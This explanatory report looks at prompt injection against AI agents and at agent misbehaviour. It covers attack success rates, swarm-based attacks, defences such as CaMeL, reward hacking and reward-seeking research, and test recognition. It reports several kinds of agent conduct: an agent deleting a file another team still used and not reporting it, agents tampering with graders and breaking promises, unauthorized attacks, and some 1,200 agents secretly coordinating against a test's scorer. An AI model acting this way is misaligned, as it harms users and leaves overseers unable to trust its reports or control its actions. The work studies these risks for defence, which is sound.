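Another of Anthropic's safeguards made the coding results worse. When a request looks like hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the stronger coding test came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to handle, but the result still suggests that a control against misuse can expose users to prompt injection.

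Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test had failed. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker could break all 40 coding scenarios on the newer Opus 5, even with probes. On Gray Swan's standard benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 in July and a 4.8% chance in September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks.

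### How retries add up

Small chances of success add up over many attempts, just as small yearly risks add up over many holders of a dangerous capability. At 2% per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.98^200 chance of succeeding at least once, or about 98%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.026%. This is why the probes protected only two of the 38 scenarios that the stronger coding attacker could break, even though they cut its success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%.

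Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate as 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Assuming that 63% of the tasks fail 7.5% of the time and the other 37% never fail fits these figures better, predicting 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If this is right, a persistent attacker will soon hijack any task that can be hijacked, so developers should aim to increase the share of tasks that cannot be.

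Retrying is also harder outside a test, because the attacker may not see what went wrong and each failure may alert somebody. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked. The chance of success before being blocked is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%,

instead of near certainty. David C accordingly advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

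Monitoring one agent helps less when the attacker sends the same message to many. If a hidden instruction works 0.1% of the time and 100,000 agents each read it once, about 100 will follow it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a study of agent security, likewise attributes the main threat of indirect injection to persistence and scale rather than to the success of a single attempt.

### Stronger attackers

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, so the equal-tools test applies here too. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by having AI models attack other models. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 copies of the attacking model shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in total. They tried to make the target perform an action unrelated to its task. The action was harmless, so that the target couldn't rely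 on recognizing something dangerous.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted the first 150 attempts.

| Target | Resisted when the attacker was the same model | Resisted when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 87% |

The three newer models resisted most attacks by equally strong models, but an agent built on an older model becomes less safe when a stronger attacker appears, even if the agent itself does not change. Attackers also succeeded more often when they made more attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon used all 320 attempts against a copy of itself, the copy resisted in only 66% of scenarios. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in about 1%.

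Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses Google normally places around its models, so these rates don't describe its products. In a smaller test with those defenses on, attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 different scenarios within 25 attempts. The results still matter because the problem had begun to look nearly solved in public tests. Recent Gemini models, for example, fail less than 1% of the time against attacks reused from the Gray Swan competition.

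Newer models can also be vulnerable to prompt injection in unfamiliar settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents from OpenAI's GPT-6 family that controlled robot arms. Instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and other material succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. The test was probably small, since those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, but none of the agents refused a task or asked for confirmation.

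### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Parameterized queries protect a database without having to detect attacks, and some researchers have tried to give AI agents the same kind of protection. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published an early design, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. One model receives only the user's request and writes a list of steps. The other reads outside text but can't use tools. The ordinary program carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against fixed rules.

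Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time of a dental appointment in an email and send that time to the user's sister. CaMeL fixes the steps before any model reads the email: find the email, extract the time and send it to the sister's address. An instruction hidden in the email therefore can't add a step that forwards the rest of the inbox. The email can only supply the time that the agent sends.

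The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of the information. A deceptive email could still give the wrong time or mislead a user who had asked for a summary.

Some tasks also become impossible or need extra help from the user, because the agent can't freely change its plan after reading something unexpected. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a fairly small loss in exchange for a guarantee, but the size of the loss depends on the work.

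*CARI* (2026) describes several related designs, including FIDES, which labels data according to how far the system should trust it, and Progent, which restricts which tools an agent may use. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a design that passes on information from untrusted text only in forms that can't contain a sentence, such as a number or a choice from a short list. An attacker might still cause a wrong choice, but can't pass a command through a yes-or-no answer. The design reduced the attack success rate to 0% in the cases tested, but a system that blocks free text can't handle every task.

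Results from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, are less encouraging. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models on which this was measured. An agent that had completed 60 tasks out of 100 would then complete only about 15 to 22. A simplified version of CaMeL reduced task completion less, but it didn't measurably reduce successful attacks. This version only checked commands before they ran, whereas the full system replaces the way an agent works, so the result doesn't refute the original design. It shows that a developer who adds only part of such a design to an existing agent may get little protection.

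A simpler rule, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. After reading a stranger's email, an agent couldn't use any tool that the stranger shouldn't control. The rule is sound, but it makes an email assistant much less useful. Asking the user to approve each important action restores some of that usefulness, as long as people read the requests before approving them.

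### What would remain

Careless deployment is the part of this risk most likely to fade. Many agents can read outside text, see private data and act without approval, although their tasks don't require all three. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to avoid giving it broad instructions. Better default settings would help more, because few users will follow such advice every day.

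Removing a weakness can take many years even when a full cure exists, as it did with SQL injection. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but according to David C, it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Attackers may exploit prompt injection sooner. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents.

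Current language models read instructions and data as one sequence, and as long as they do, they will have no boundary between the two. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Four years later, developers can make attacks much rarer, and designs like CaMeL can limit the damage for tasks that an agent can plan in advance. Nobody has yet shown that a model which reads untrusted text and acts freely on it can withstand a strong, persistent attacker, though a new kind of model might change this.

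Some of the risk would remain even with a perfect boundary between instructions and data. People often want an agent to act on what others write, for example by handling customer requests or following a program's setup instructions. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that systems which separate planning from execution can't handle tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. The agent then has to judge whom to trust, and a fraudulent request may look exactly like a genuine one, which is also why phishing persists.

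The strongest evidence that the model weakness is transient would be a general-purpose agent that completes nearly as many tasks as an undefended one and stays secure as attackers improve. Outside testers would have to let attackers adapt to the agent's defenses, give them thousands of attempts, and repeat the test with the next generation of attacking models. If the share of scenarios in which attacks succeed stayed near zero, the comparison with SQL injection would be much more convincing than it is now. Companies would have to treat defending their agents as a permanent expense if each new generation of attackers broke agents that had passed the previous test, as Gemini 4 Argon did with the Flash models.

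## Misbehavior by AI agents as they grow abler and more numerous

An AI agent can cause harm even when no outsider has interfered with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

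If AI agents misbehave because of careless training, developers can correct the problem as they learn more. But if the cause is training capable systems with imperfect measures of success, misbehavior will keep returning in new forms for as long as developers train them that way.

### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The grader may be another AI model or a simple program, such as a set of tests that code has to pass. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

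OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a well-known example from 2016, in which an agent played a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

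Developers can change the scoring in a game, but useful work is harder to score. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give one reason why reward functions, the rules that turn results into scores, are rarely perfect. People tend to reward the steps they think lead to a goal as well as the goal itself. For example, a company that wants reliable software might reward an agent for passing tests, because good code usually passes them. The agent could then earn the reward by editing the tests, without making the software reliable.

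Reward hacking is a type of behavior, while reward-seeking is a way of making decisions in which the model works out what would earn a high score and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that either can occur without the other. The boat agent hacked its reward but had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might see that it could cheat on a test but do the job properly because the grader would probably catch it, in which case its good behavior would depend on expecting to be checked.

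### Large differences between models

The best evidence that present training causes the cheating is that some models cheat far less than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, it counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. The table shows some of the 20 models. The Claude and Grok figures come from an InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

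| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. If cheating simply grew with ability, the leading companies' newest models would be among the worst. Rates also vary widely within a single company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, InternetUA reports.

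Reinforcement learning can also teach good habits. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and its behavior improved on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got the same result with a small open model, which improved even in subjects the training had not covered. The method worked much less well on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect those models needed better training data or had less room to improve.

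But newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported on simulated cybersecurity exercises with the model's usual blocks on hacking turned off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then got the best score on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or the two tests may measure different behaviors, since a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still carry out unauthorized attacks in a hacking exercise.

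The number of cases can also stay the same when the rate of misbehavior falls. If a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a month and cheat in 8% of them, there are 800 cases. If the rate falls to 0.8% but the agents do ten times as many tasks, there are still 800. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from AISI that the consequences could grow even at a constant cheating rate, because abler models could do more damage and cheat in ways that are harder to detect. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because it used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and that model may have missed some.

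### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

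1. The researchers generate thousands of artificial memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.
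3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding job. The copy of a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing, but only 9% of the time when they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of documents therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

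The later versions may just have become better at absorbing documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between different parties' harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The late version sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders more than the early one did. When users and leaders conflicted, the versions differed much less. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

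Training that rewards cheating appears to have the same effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained one of OpenAI's open models on coding tasks until it learned to alter the tests. In the coding-style experiment, the grader's preference shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

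The o3 result may not apply to every model. It comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and a released model would also have had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This may be because Olmo's training differed from o3's, but nobody yet knows which differences matter.

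### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, and reward-seeking is one of these. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

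1. Early in training, a model comes across narrow tricks that each work in one environment, such as a bug in a particular game. Much more rarely, it tries a general strategy of working out what the grader checks and supplying that.
2. Training strengthens a strategy each time it earns a high score.
3. When developers divide the same amount of training among more environments, each narrow trick gets less practice. The general strategy gets practice in all of them.
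4. If practice in one environment carries over to the others, the general strategy eventually overtakes the tricks.

In an example with invented figures, a model is at first 1,000 times as likely to use a given trick as to reason about the grader, and any strategy that earns reward throughout training becomes 10,000 times stronger. With one environment, both strategies grow by that factor, so the trick stays 1,000 times ahead. With two environments, each with its own trick, reasoning about the grader still grows 10,000-fold, but each trick gets half of the training and grows 100-fold, so it is only ten times ahead. With four environments, reasoning about the grader is as strong as each trick, and with eight it is about three times as strong.

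An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggested the same relationship between varied training and reward-seeking. In a comment on it, one reader stressed that the effect depends on the fourth step, the transfer of learning between environments. The reader added that reasoning about reward might also improve faster than other strategies, because it can lead the model to try more effective approaches.

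The weak point of this argument is that honest work is also a general strategy. A model that tries to do what its users want scores well in every environment with an accurate grader. Variety therefore explains why narrow tricks become less successful, but not why reward-seeking would beat honesty. That depends on the grader's mistakes, since reward-seeking scores higher whenever a grader accepts a faked result or marks down an honest admission of failure. Developers can reduce these mistakes, but they can hardly remove all of them from thousands of environments.

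In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research considers it far from certain that models with such motives will arise. One technique that may prevent them is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable. Training then rewards the model for following its instructions instead of breaking them, so it does less damage to the model's honesty.

The evidence suggests that the pressure on models to cheat will persist, but that its strength can change. Developers will probably always train on scores that are sometimes wrong, and more capable models will find more of the errors. How often models cheat depends heavily on how carefully developers check their graders, and developers will have to repeat those checks for every new set of training tasks.

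### Tests that a model may recognize

Low cheating rates are reassuring only if models behave the same way outside tests. The late version of o3 shows why they might not, since its honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Models also recognize some tests. In one of several hand-picked examples from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between a grader's preferred coding style and the one users preferred. It treated the choice as a test and chose the users' style.

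A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is aware of being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A fall in a model's cheating rate could therefore reflect better training, a better ability to recognize tests, or both.

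A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. If it suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, it could not use that suspicion to tell when nobody was checking, and it would have no reason to behave differently. Testers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use, and whether it behaves differently when it does not suspect one. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents models from memorizing the answers, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

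Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real work. But a model that understands its situation better will notice subtler signs of a test, so this problem may grow as models improve. Højmark and colleagues avoided part of the problem by keeping the grader's preferences out of the test itself. They are unsure whether their method will keep working, since a more capable model might detect that somebody had implanted the information.

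### Safety that rests on limited ability

Protections, like risks, can be temporary. Transient safety is safety that comes from a limit likely to disappear, such as a model's inability to carry out a long, complicated plan. While the limit lasts, the model can't do much damage, whatever its motives.

Some of the reassurance about current models is of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, examines whether Mythos Preview might, for example, tamper with safety research inside the company. The assessment relies partly on Anthropic's judgment that the model could not deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence of its good behavior. For harm to occur, the model has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed:

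chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but rated the risk from misbehavior "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors, and staff let it work more independently. If better training makes a model attempt misbehavior one-fifth as often, but greater ability makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the overall risk doubles.

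As models grow abler, their good behavior also becomes weaker evidence that they have no harmful goals. Anthropic argues that its earlier models could not have hidden a consistent harmful goal across so much use, so the lack of warning signs was good evidence that they had none. To take invented figures, suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a harmful goal, and would show signs of it 95% of the time because it is bad at hiding it. If nobody sees any signs, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If the model is better at hiding the goal and would show signs only 20% of the time, the same clean record lowers the chance only to about 4%. People therefore need other kinds of evidence as models get better at hiding their goals.

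Records of actual misbehavior are still fairly reassuring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived somebody. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also thinks these agents have shown nowhere near the ability needed to keep a rogue operation running against a determined effort to shut it down.

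Both findings describe the agents of 2026 and could change with the next generation. Developers therefore have to build lasting protections before the current limits disappear. One such protection is restricting what an agent can access, which limits the damage from both prompt injections and the agent's own misbehavior. Anthropic admits that it found errors in its training, monitoring and security while developing Mythos Preview. It did not consider the errors dangerous at that model's level of ability, but said the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

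### When many agents work at once

As AI spreads, it creates further risks that nobody can find by testing just one model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. One is monoculture, in which many people rely on one model or a few, so a subtle flaw appears everywhere. The other is cascading failure, in which one agent's mistake sets off others in connected systems.

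Monoculture can be dangerous even if it doesn't raise the average number of failures. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious breakdown. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten hospitals have one in a typical year, and their neighbors can take in patients. If all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw causes every breakdown, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 hospitals fail together about once every 100 years and none fail in the other years.

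One correction to a shared model can protect everyone who uses it. AI can also spread without everyone relying on the same model. Hospitals, for example, could use equally capable models from different developers, although similar training methods might still give those models similar faults. How long this risk lasts depends partly on how many independent developers remain and whether customers spread their business among them.

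Cascades are an old problem in systems that Perrow would call tightly coupled. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% at its lowest point, and much of the fall and recovery took place within half an hour. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks after sharp price moves. Similar pauses could limit cascades among AI agents, but each industry would need its own, since a hospital, for example, can't suspend its work as easily as a stock exchange can.

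Misconduct might also spread from one agent to another, as a disease does. Suppose, with invented figures, that each cheating agent exposes three others to its example and that 40% of them copy it. Each cheating agent then leads to 1.2 new ones on average, and cheating spreads. If each exposes only two others, the average is 0.8 and cheating dies out. Companies could therefore contain cheating by limiting how many other agents see each agent's work. But this would also reduce cooperation, which is often the reason for using a team of agents.

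Attempts to keep agents apart can also fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so this was reward hacking on a large scale.

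According to METR, the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time can therefore overstate how much protection its limited ability provides. A developer who relies on that protection also has to test what hundreds of copies can do together.
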